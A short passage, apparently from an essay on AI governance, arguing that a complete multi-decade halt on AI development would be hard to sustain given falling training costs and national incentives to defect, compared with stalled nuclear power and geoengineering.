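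The argument is much stronger against a complete halt lasting several decades. Such a halt would have to survive falling training costs and the temptation for any one country to break it. Nuclear power and geoengineering have stalled for that long, but neither offered a country a quick and overwhelming advantage. If AI doesn't offer one either, because the forecasts are wrong or progress runs into obstacles, a long halt would be easier to maintain and would matter less.
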